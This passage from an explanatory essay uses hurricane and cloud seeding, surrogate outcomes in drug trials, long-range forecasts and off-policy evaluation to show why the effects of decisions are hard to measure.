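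Randomisation deals with the part in curly brackets. Suppose the crew finds a suitable storm and then tosses a coin to decide whether to seed it. The coin does not depend on how the storm would have behaved, so the two groups have the same Y(0) on average. Any one trial can still put more of the naturally weakening storms in one group by chance, but this matters less as the number of storms grows. The researchers don't need to know what makes hurricanes weaken, or even which features to measure.

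But randomisation gives only the average effect. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of storm and two possible accounts of what seeding does to them. The numbers are changes in wind speed, in percentage points.

| Kind of storm | Without seeding | With seeding, account 1 | With seeding, account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −15 | +15 |
| B | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| C | +10 | +5 | −5 |
| D | +20 | +15 | −15 |

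Under account 1, seeding weakens every storm by 5 points. Under account 2, it strengthens storms of kind A by 25 points and kind B by 5, and weakens kind C by 15 and kind D by 35. The average effect is −5 points under both accounts. If researchers can't tell the kinds apart beforehand, even a very large trial couldn't show which account is right, because the seeded group would have the same mixture of −15, −5, +5 and +15 under both.

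People in Savannah had wanted to know what the dry ice did to one hurricane. A trial with thousands of storms could have provided useful evidence about how often seeding changes a hurricane's course, but it could not have shown what their hurricane would have done without seeding.

### How many hurricanes would it take?

The size of a trial depends on how the effect compares with natural variation. Suppose that, over about half a day, natural changes in a hurricane's strongest winds have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. (This means that about two thirds of the changes lie within 15 points of the average.) Suppose also that seeding really does reduce the winds by 5 points. The usual formula for the number of storms in each group is

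n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when seeding does nothing, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Here n = 2 × 225 × 7.84 / 25, or about 141 storms in each group.

This figure is only illustrative, but it is of the right order of magnitude. Senesac writes in her history for the National Weather Service that scientists eventually realised they would need several hundred experiments to test the idea. Stormfury had seeded on eight days in eleven hurricane seasons. At that rate, 141 seeded days would have taken almost 200 years, and two days in the same storm are not fully separate tests.

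A larger effect would have been much easier to find. Because the formula divides by δ², an effect of 15 points needs only about 16 storms in each group, but even 16 seeded days would have taken 22 years. Safety rules limited the numbers by allowing the team to seed a hurricane only if there was at most a 10% chance of its centre coming within 50 miles of a populated coast in the next 24 hours. The U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY Annual Report, 1970* states that no hurricane qualified in 1970.

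Under the same assumptions, chance alone could have produced Stormfury's record. If natural changes average zero with a standard deviation of 15 points, winds fall by 10 points or more about a quarter of the time. Across eight independent days, the chance of at least four such falls is then about one in eight, even if seeding does nothing. The choice of intense storms probably made natural falls even more likely.

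### Deciding whether to seed

Officials could not wait 200 years to decide what to do about the next hurricane. In 1972 Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North analysed this decision in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*. They considered three possibilities, that seeding weakens a hurricane's winds by 15% on average, that it does nothing, or that it strengthens them by 10% on average. They judged that before Debbie, meteorologists would have put the probabilities at about 15%, 75% and 10%. After Debbie the figures were 49%, 49% and 2%, because two large falls in wind speed in a row would be fairly unusual if seeding did nothing and very unusual if it strengthened the winds.

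They then imagined a hurricane about twelve hours from the coast that would cause $100 million of property damage if its winds stayed the same. They estimated the natural standard deviation at 15.6%, which gave these probabilities:

| Change in winds before landfall | Property damage | Chance without seeding | Chance with seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 25% or more | $336 million | 5.4% | 3.8% |
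| Rise of 10–25% | $191 million | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| Less than 10% either way | $100 million | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Fall of 10–25% | $47 million | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Fall of 25% or more | $16 million | 5.4% | 17.2% |

Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding. With seeding it is about $94 million, including $250,000 for the operation. On these figures, seeding would reduce the expected loss by about 19%.

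Officials might still have been reluctant to seed a hurricane, because people would blame the government if it then grew stronger, even if it would have grown anyway. Howard and colleagues treated this as an extra cost of seeding. They set it at half the property damage for the largest rise in the winds, 30% for the smaller rise, and 5% if the winds barely changed. This raised the expected loss with seeding to about $111 million, which removed most of its advantage over the $116 million expected without seeding.

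The table also shows why one hurricane could not have settled whether seeding was the right choice. Even if all the estimates were correct, about 18% of seeded hurricanes would have strengthened by at least 10% before landfall. And 26% of unseeded hurricanes would have weakened by at least 10%, making the decision not to seed look wise.

Howard, who had named the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, distinguished between a good decision and a good outcome. A good decision makes sense given the person's knowledge, options and wants, while a good outcome is one the person is glad to get. Good decisions make good outcomes more likely but don't guarantee them, and a reckless choice can also turn out well.

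This distinction also applies to the 1972 analysis. The later flights into unseeded hurricanes suggest that its 49% probability that seeding worked was far too high. The analysis could still have been a good one if 49% was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, which is debatable because meteorologists then knew little about how often storms like Debbie weaken naturally. Readers can debate it because Howard and colleagues published their probabilities and costs. Someone who knew only that officials had ordered the seeding, and what the storm then did, would have much less evidence for judging the decision.

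People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know they shouldn't. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, which describes five experiments with university students. In one case, a man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students judged this decision more favourably if they read that the man had survived than if he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

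In other cases the students rated a decision-maker's competence, or how willing they would be to let that person decide for them, and these ratings were also higher after a good outcome. In gambles for money, the students thought a choice had been better reasoned if the rejected option turned out badly. Yet when Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes should count in such judgements, students generally said no.

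Learning from outcomes is sometimes reasonable. If a doctor knows things that we don't, a patient's recovery is some evidence that the doctor chose well. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by making clear to the students that they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. When we can't see someone's reasons, we have to give outcomes some weight, but a single outcome may deserve very little.

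### Randomised trials of rain and snow

Rain clouds and winter storms over mountains are more common than hurricanes and less dangerous to experiment on, so researchers could randomise the seeding. Neyman, who had invented the notation of potential outcomes, and two colleagues analysed the results of one early trial, Project Whitetop in Missouri, and found that rainfall was lower on average with seeding. Another statistician, John Flueck, divided the same data by cloud height and found substantial increases in rain for medium-height clouds and significant decreases for the tallest ones. Tribus thought both findings could be right, since an average over all clouds can hide opposite effects in different kinds.

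But if researchers divide their data in enough ways, they are likely to find some group with an impressive result by chance. It is safer to name the promising group in advance and run a new trial. Researchers in Florida did this in a two-part experiment on cumulus clouds. The first part seemed promising, but the second was inconclusive, according to NOAA.

Researchers have also struggled to find an effect in more recent trials. A trial in Wyoming used two neighbouring mountain ranges. When clouds over both were suitable, researchers chose one range at random, seeded its clouds with silver iodide from generators on the ground, and used the other range for comparison. This controlled for much of the natural variation, because the same storm usually crossed both ranges. In 2018, Roy Rasmussen and colleagues reported an estimate, based on 118 usable cases over six winters, that seeding had increased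 snowfall by about 3%. If seeding had no effect, a result at least this favourable would still occur 28% of the time, so the trial could not show that seeding had worked.

Israel had seeded clouds routinely since the 1970s, largely because earlier randomised trials seemed to show that seeding increased rain by around 15%. A new trial, Israel-4, ran in the north of the country from 2013 to 2020. Yoav Benjamini and colleagues reported in 2023 that rainfall was 1.8% higher with seeding, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11% to +16%. The result was compatible with a useful increase, no effect or a modest decrease.

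Neither trial showed that seeding is useless. An increase of a few percent is hard to detect when one storm can easily bring twice as much rain as another, as the sample-size formula shows. Operators might still find such an increase worth paying for, because silver iodide is cheap compared with water in a dry region.

Rasmussen and colleagues also used a computer model to estimate the missing outcome. They simulated the Wyoming storms with and without seeding and found an average precipitation increase of 5%, with the middle half of their estimates between 3% and 7%. Since only about 30% of the area's annual precipitation came from suitable clouds, this would add about 1.5% to the yearly total. Grossmann and Emanuel (2012), in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?*, similarly used a storm model to study whether pumps that cool the sea surface could be a cost-effective way to weaken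 hurricanes. A simulation can show both potential outcomes, but only for the simulated storm. Researchers can check the unseeded runs against unseeded weather and the seeded runs against seeded weather, but they can't check the difference between the two for any single real storm.

### When one case can be enough

Tribus, a senior official in the US Department of Commerce, thought researchers relied too much on randomisation. Aircraft and crews were expensive, and experimenters were flying about half their missions without seeding, only for comparison. He thought they would learn more by measuring many things about each cloud and checking the measurements against a detailed physical prediction.

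Some experimenters saved money by seeding on two flights out of three. This loses little precision. With the assumptions of the hurricane example, a trial would need about 212 seeded and 106 unseeded storms, instead of 141 of each. The number of unseeded storms falls by a quarter, though the total rises from 282 to 318. (Randomising can also help to keep advisers honest about actions that nobody ends up taking, but this was not its purpose here.)

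Tribus's main argument was that a single case can sometimes be convincing. If a man who claimed to be clairvoyant predicted next week's front page of the New York Times down to the misprints, nobody would ask for a control group. Tribus expressed this with Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let x be the probability that seeding works, as judged before the experiment. Let y be the chance of seeing the result if seeding works, and z the chance of seeing it if seeding does not. Afterwards the probability that seeding works is

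p = 1 / [1 + ((1 − x)/x) × (z/y)].

Suppose x is 10% and y is 50%. If the result is a fall in a hurricane's winds that happens naturally a quarter of the time, then z is 25% and p rises only to 18%. If the result happens naturally only once in 10,000 cases, p rises to 99.8%. In Tribus's own example, he promises to burn General Electric's monogram into a cloud over Schenectady at a stated time. One success would be almost enough to show that he had caused it. If he only made a small hole, he would need many randomised trials, because clouds often have holes.

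Tribus also insisted that researchers state their prediction before looking at the results. Langmuir had seeded clouds in New Mexico on a weekly schedule and then reported a seven-day cycle in rainfall across the country. Tribus thought this would have been powerful evidence if Langmuir had predicted it, but a person who searches through enough data will find patterns that arose by chance.

So Tribus accepted that randomisation is essential when no single result would be very surprising. But researchers may be wrong about what would be surprising. In Stormfury, a new outer eyewall followed by weaker winds looked like a sign of successful seeding. With the same x and y, someone who believed that this happens naturally in only 1% of cases would calculate from one success that p is 85%, and conclude that seeding probably works. If the true figure is 25%, p is only 18%. Physical theory can help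 to estimate z, but the surest way is to watch many unseeded clouds. Tribus agreed that researchers must observe some unseeded clouds in the same detail as seeded ones, though he thought a few would be enough.

In early 2017, the SNOWIE project found a much better signature of cloud seeding over the mountains of Idaho. An aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, releasing silver iodide into clouds that contained supercooled water but were producing little snow. As the wind carried the silver iodide away, radar showed snow forming in a zigzag that matched the aircraft's path, a pattern natural snowfall would not produce. Jeffrey French and colleagues published the first of these results in 2018.

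The cloud on either side of the lines was the control group. It was part of the same storm at the same moment and differed mainly in having received no silver iodide, so it gave a good idea of what the air inside the lines would have done without seeding. This was close to comparing the two identical pieces of copper.

In 2020, Katja Friedrich and colleagues used radar and snow gauges to estimate the snow produced by cloud seeding on three days. Twenty minutes of seeding yielded about 120,000 cubic metres of water on one day, 86 minutes yielded about 240,000 on another, and 24 minutes yielded about 340,000 on the third. The snow that fell over the gauges amounted to between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres of water. These small amounts are better evidence that seeding can make snow than the much larger changes in Hurricane Debbie's winds were that seeding could weaken hurricanes.

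The zigzags do not show how well seeding works in general. The researchers could measure the extra snow on these days because little was falling naturally, and in a heavier storm the lines might be invisible even if seeding added snow. Some of the moisture might also have fallen as snow farther downwind without seeding, so part of the gain in one valley may have been a loss in another. Three good days also reveal little about a whole winter, which includes many storms with no suitable cloud. A water company deciding whether a season of seeding is worth its cost still needs an estimate of the average effect, either from a trial like Wyoming's or from a model it has some reason to trust.

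## Outcomes that arrive too late to check a decision, 1989 to today

A company that seeds clouds can measure the snow the same winter, but many other decisions take years to produce results. A school reform may change what pupils earn as adults, and decades may pass before a flood tests a flood defence. Even a perfect randomised experiment can't measure an outcome before it happens, and by then someone else may be making the decisions.

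### How much of a record arrives in time

Suppose a decision-maker makes decisions at a steady rate, each outcome takes L years to appear, and a successor takes over after R years. Only the decisions from the first R − L years will have shown their outcomes by then. As a share of all the decisions, that is

share checked = 1 − L/R,

or zero if L is greater than R.

If a forecasting centre uses a weather model for one year, it can check 97% of the model's ten-day forecasts before replacing it. If an official serves for twelve years and her policies take ten years to show results, she will see the results of 17% of them before she leaves, all from her first two years. If she serves for eight years, she will see none. Mistakes also accumulate during the wait, so an official who approves ten projects a year on a mistaken principle will have approved 100 of them before the first ten-year result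 comes in.

Leading AI models are overtaken much sooner than officials leave their posts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into one index of language models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks. If people always switched to the leader, they could check about 80% of a typical model's decisions before replacing it if the outcomes took ten days to arrive, and none if they took two months. At that rate, about 75 models would take the lead before a policy that needed ten years to work showed its result.

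The models people rely on change less often than the leader in Epoch AI's count, because people don't always switch to the new leader and because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. But those models would have to change far less often for a ten-year outcome to arrive while the same model was still in use.

A decision-maker who stays long enough to see the results also has to deal with overlapping outcomes. Suppose a government starts one ten-year policy every year for ten years. It will eventually have ten results, but policies started a year apart share nine of their ten years, including any recession or war in those years. If the luck in each result came entirely from yearly shocks that affected every policy equally, the average of the ten results would be about as reliable as the average of one and a half independent results.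 Starting all ten policies in the same year would be worse, because they would share every shock and count as a single result.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Researchers often try to avoid a long wait by using a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome that matters. Doctors treating heart attack survivors did this in the 1980s.

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Afterwards many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Survivors with frequent extra beats were also more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, which doctors could soon confirm from a recording of the heart,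 and it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this at 27 centres from the mid-1980s. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats by at least 80%. They then randomised only the patients for whom they had found one, so the treatment, judged by the surrogate outcome, had already succeeded in everyone who entered the comparison. Some patients received the drug and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

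In April 1989 the organisers stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full counts in 1991, covering an average of ten months in the trial per patient.

| | Patients | Deaths from arrhythmia | Deaths from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 43 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 26 (3.5%) |

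The drugs more than doubled the death rate, mainly through arrhythmia, the cause of death doctors had hoped to prevent. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine. It increased deaths in the first two weeks and did not improve survival later, according to *Clock-Modulating Activities of the Anti-Arrhythmic Drug Moricizine*.

A much smaller trial had pointed to the danger in 1980. Researchers randomised 95 patients with suspected heart attacks to a similar drug, lorcainide, or a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that at six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients who had started on lorcainide were dead, compared with 1 of 47 on the placebo. It also reports that among the patients still available for testing, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The dead could not be tested for arrhythmias, so lorcainide's result would have improved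 if the drug had killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias.

The trial's investigators attributed the deaths to chance. They did not publish the trial until 1993, and doctors used drugs of this class widely in the meantime, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

The larger trial could reveal the error because the drugs caused deaths within months. If the deaths had taken fifteen years to appear, doctors would have had little evidence except the recordings, which looked excellent.

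### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let D be 1 for a patient who gets the treatment and 0 for one who does not. Let S be the surrogate and Y the later outcome. The criterion is

P(Y | S, D) = P(Y | S),

where the bar means "given". Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, learning whether the patient had the treatment must not change their forecast of the outcome. In the heart trial, patients with equally few extra beats would have needed the same risk of death with and without the drug.

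The following invented figures show how a drug can fail this test.

| | Share of patients without the drug | Their risk of death | Share of patients with the drug | Their risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 50% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Few extra beats | 50% | 4% | 90% | 9% |
| All patients | 100% | 7% | 100% | 9.7% |

The drug improves the surrogate by cutting the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 50% to 10%. The surrogate predicts death with or without the drug. Applying the old risks to the new shares would predict a death rate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.6%. The actual rate rises from 7% to 9.7%, because the drug also harms the heart in a way that counting extra beats doesn't detect. Among patients with few extra beats, the risk is 9% with the drug and 4% without it, so the drug fails Prentice's criterion.

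To discover this, the researcher needs to know how many patients died on the drug, even though the surrogate was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

A surrogate can also fail when the treatment's whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that Prentice's criterion also rules out hidden factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose an app sends more notifications. People open it more often, and the interruptions gradually drive them away. In the company's old records, people who opened the app more tended to remain users, but only because people with plenty of free time did both. The company would see usage rise and wrongly expect to keep more of its users. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

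### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (working paper 2019, journal version 2026), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several. Their method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and some short-term outcomes, S, but has not run long enough to record the long-term outcome, Y. The other contains older records of both S and Y.

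Let X stand for background characteristics such as age. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome in the old records among people with the same S and X:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X, old records].

The researchers calculate this value for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment was randomised, they estimate the long-term effect by comparing the averages of the two groups:

effect = E[μ(S, X) | D=1] − E[μ(S, X) | D=0].

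*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

1. Unconfoundedness. Among people with the same X, treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Randomisation ensures this.
2. Surrogacy. Among people in the experiment with the same S and X, treatment gives no further information about Y. This is Prentice's criterion with background characteristics added.
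3. Comparability. People with the same S and X have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the experiment as in the old records.

Athey and her colleagues tested the index on data from a randomised trial of job training in California. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years, so Athey's team could compare the index's estimate with the measured effect. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year results directly, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the early outcomes.

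This extra precision can mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online companies and universities, who warned that the narrow error margins of such estimates do not account for the possibility that the underlying assumptions are false.

The experts were fairly positive about short experiments. They agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, and they thought the published literature exaggerated the problem because reversals make better stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that estimates from another company's early data were indistinguishable from the effect on its revenue over 18 months.

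But reversals do happen, particularly when a change affects quality. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality posts for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. The experts also noted that companies usually stop an experiment early if it is obviously going badly. Few long experiments therefore involve very harmful changes, so the companies have little evidence about how well their surrogates detect harm.

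The surrogacy assumption fails when a new kind of decision-maker affects the outcome in ways that the old records do not capture. Suppose that in those records, 60% of people who had a job after 18 months were also working years later, compared with 20% of everyone else. Without help, 30% of people have a job after 18 months, and the index correctly predicts that 32% will be working years later. A new adviser raises the 18-month share to 50%, so the index predicts that 40% will be working years later.

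However, the adviser has done this by putting an extra 20% of people into temporary posts that teach them nothing, and only 10% of that group work later. The true figure is 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 20%, or 30%, which is worse than with no help. Randomisation would not have revealed the mistake, because the two groups were fairly chosen and the early jobs were real. The mistake was to assume that having a job after 18 months still predicted later work as well as it used to. If the adviser served everyone, leaving no group without help, the same error would count as a failure of comparability.

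Lucas had made a similar point about equations fitted under an old economic policy. Sigerson and colleagues describe a case from the technology industry. In past experiments, the share of people who use a product after seven days may have predicted the share who use it after 60 days. If a team then raises the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, that figure no longer predicts the 60-day one. Most of the experts thought that a surrogate, such as the seven-day figure, works well only for the kinds of changes researchers used to develop it. They concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

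### Forecasts over 25 years

A surrogate is useful only if it helps forecast the later outcome, but there is little evidence about how well people forecast events decades away. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most arguments about this relied on anecdotes. A proper experiment would take at least ten years. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and even a precise one may be hard to check if nobody still collects the necessary data.

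In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for the probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. One rule always forecast no change. The other always used the frequency with which the changes eventually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

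| | Always "no change" | Eventual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

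Everyone did worse over longer periods. Experts on nuclear weapons still beat the other forecasters after 25 years, but experts on borders had no such advantage. On average, the nuclear experts had given a 72% chance to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts had given 52% and 13%.

This shows that some skill can last for 25 years, at least on questions the researchers chose because the answers change slowly. The evidence is thin, though. There were only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 25-year nuclear forecasts included five cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power, but these came from only three events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Two of these countries were counted twice because the researchers had asked about them in both years. Pakistan's tests also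 followed India's, so the three events were not independent.

Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war. In 1997, the experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no war happened, and would have scored worse if one had. The researchers point out that we have only one run of history, so we can't tell whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. If the risk had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

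Discussion does not easily settle such questions either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

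### Why delay is worse for a decision-maker

Delay is a problem even for forecasters who don't affect the system they predict. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around 1758. He died in 1742, so nobody could use the comet to decide how far to trust him during his lifetime. But when it appeared in December 1758, people could check his forecast and any other proposed date against that one observation.

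Forecasters of systems that their forecasts do not affect can sometimes shorten the wait with hindcasts, which test a method on past data. A researcher with a new method for forecasting sea level over 30 years can run it on the data available in 1990 and score it this year, although there are few separate 30-year periods to test it on.

Researchers can't test a new decision-maker the same way, because the old outcomes followed from other people's actions. Estimating the new decision-maker's results from records of those actions requires further assumptions, especially when the actions form long sequences. Without such estimates, researchers must start an experiment now and keep the groups separate until the outcome arrives. That may mean withholding a treatment for decades from people who would have benefited, or continuing to give people a treatment that harms them.

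Suppose a minister had reformed the schools in 1705 to make the country richer by 1758. People in 1758 could not have known how rich the country would have been without the reform. Waiting longer would not have helped, because each year would have added other causes of the country's wealth.

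## Judging a policy from records made under another policy, 2000 to today

Hospitals, courts and companies keep records of millions of past decisions and their outcomes. Instead of running a new experiment, researchers can sometimes use these records to try to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation. Unlike a weather archive, which can be used to score any new forecast, these records contain only the results of the actions that people took.

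### The defendants whom judges jailed

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The court can learn whether she would come back for trial only if the judge releases her.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could make better release decisions than New York City judges had. They trained it on the city's records to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, the records don't show whether he would have appeared. Released defendants of the same age with the same charge may be a poor guide, because the judge saw him in court and may have jailed him for a reason that the file does not mention.

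The researchers got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The researchers let the algorithm choose ten more defendants to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and they already know which of the 90 failed to appear. If six of the ten did, 12 failures remain among the other 80, so the algorithm has done better than the strict judge, who had 14 failures while jailing the same number of people.

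This method can test the algorithm's choice of additional people to jail, but not what would happen if the algorithm released any of the ten whom even the lenient judge jailed. The study's best-known figures depend partly on such releases. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime (which here mainly meant failing to appear) by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers had to estimate the jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar people whom judges had released. Judges may also have had aims that were not built into the algorithm. The researchers checked some of these, including violent crime and racial disparities, and found improvements, but they could not check everything a judge might reasonably care about.

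Judges sometimes know something useful that an algorithm doesn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

Bail is an easy case in one respect. A defendant in jail can't skip her court date, so we know one of her two potential outcomes in advance. With most decisions, both outcomes are uncertain, and many decisions come in long sequences.

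### Reweighting old records

Suppose a hospital's doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients with a certain condition, and a researcher wants to know how patients would fare under a policy that gave it to 80%. The records cover 1,000 patients. Of the 200 who got the drug, 150 survived, and of the 800 who did not, 480 survived.

The new policy would give the drug to four times as many people, so the researcher counts each treated patient 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. She counts each untreated patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. Her estimate of survival under the new policy is

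(150 × 4 + 480 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 72%.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) traces its use for sequences of decisions to a 2000 paper by Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh. They worked in reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns a policy from rewards.

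For a sequence, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the patient's recorded states, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the actions the doctors took. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The probability of the whole sequence under that policy is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

To find the record's weight, the researcher divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The terms that begin with P describe how the disease responds to treatment. They are the same under both policies, so they cancel. What remains is a product of one ratio for each decision:

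w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

If r is the outcome in each record, the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × r over all records. The researcher doesn't need to know how the disease works, which makes the method attractive for evaluating a policy that nobody understands.

But the product works less well as the sequence gets longer. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy took that action half the time. Any record that departs from the new policy even once has a weight of zero. Half the records are usable after one decision, a quarter after two, about one in 1,000 after ten, and about one in a million after twenty.

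A hospital with 100,000 records would therefore have about 98 usable ones for a policy with ten decisions, and probably none for a policy with twenty. If 80% of the 98 patients survived, the standard error would be about four percentage points, so the hospital could detect a large improvement in survival but not a small one.

Researchers can usually make estimates more precise when some results arrive before the final decision. A result on Tuesday can't depend on a decision on Friday, so they can weight it using only the decisions up to Tuesday. However, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed two-step examples in which this made estimates less precise. The method doesn't help if the only outcome is whether the patient survives at the end.

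### Predicting the outcomes instead

A researcher can also use the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment and then simulate the new policy in the model. In the simplest version, she counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and uses these frequencies as probabilities.

This makes better use of the data, because a record that departs from the new policy on the second day still helps her estimate what happens on the first and third. However, the answer may be wrong if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the model correctly predicts 60% survival without the drug but predicts 90% with it, when the true figure is 75%. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%, instead of the correct 72%.

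Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. Let q(s, a) be the model's prediction for action a in state s, and let q(s, new) be its average prediction when the new policy chooses the action. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

q(s, new) + w × [r − q(s, a)].

The first term is the model's estimate. The second corrects that estimate using the model's errors on the recorded patients. In the example, the model's predictions are 15 points too high for patients who got the drug. These patients make up 20% of the records and have a weight of 4, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × −15, or −12 points. This lowers the estimate from 84% to the correct 72%.

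Suppose the model is right but the weights are wrong, perhaps because the hospital never recorded how doctors chose and the researcher misjudged it. The model's errors average zero in both the treated and untreated groups, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the answer is still 72%. The estimate is therefore correct if either the model or the weights are correct.

The method does not offer this protection if both parts are wrong. Suppose the researcher uses the faulty model and also believes that doctors gave the drug to 40% of patients, when they actually gave it to 20%. She gives treated patients a weight of 2 instead of 4, corrects the model by only 6 points, and gets 78%.

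### Actions missing from the records

All these methods require two conditions. The first is overlap, which means the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy might take in the same state. In symbols, π_old(a | s) must be greater than zero wherever π_new(a | s) is. Otherwise the weight involves a division by zero.

Suppose 20% of patients had weak hearts, and doctors never gave them large amounts of fluid. Doctors gave large amounts to half of the other patients, and 80% of those who received them survived. The new policy would give large amounts to everyone.

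A researcher who evaluates the new policy using only the patients whose treatment matched it will get a survival rate of 80%. But none of those patients had a weak heart, and 20% of all patients do. If only 30% of weak-hearted patients would survive so much fluid, the true rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. The records are compatible with any true rate from 64%, if all the weak-hearted patients would die, to 84%, if they would all live. The researcher could use a model to estimate the missing survival rate, assuming that weak-hearted patients respond like everyone else, but doctors may have withheld the fluid because they knew this was false.

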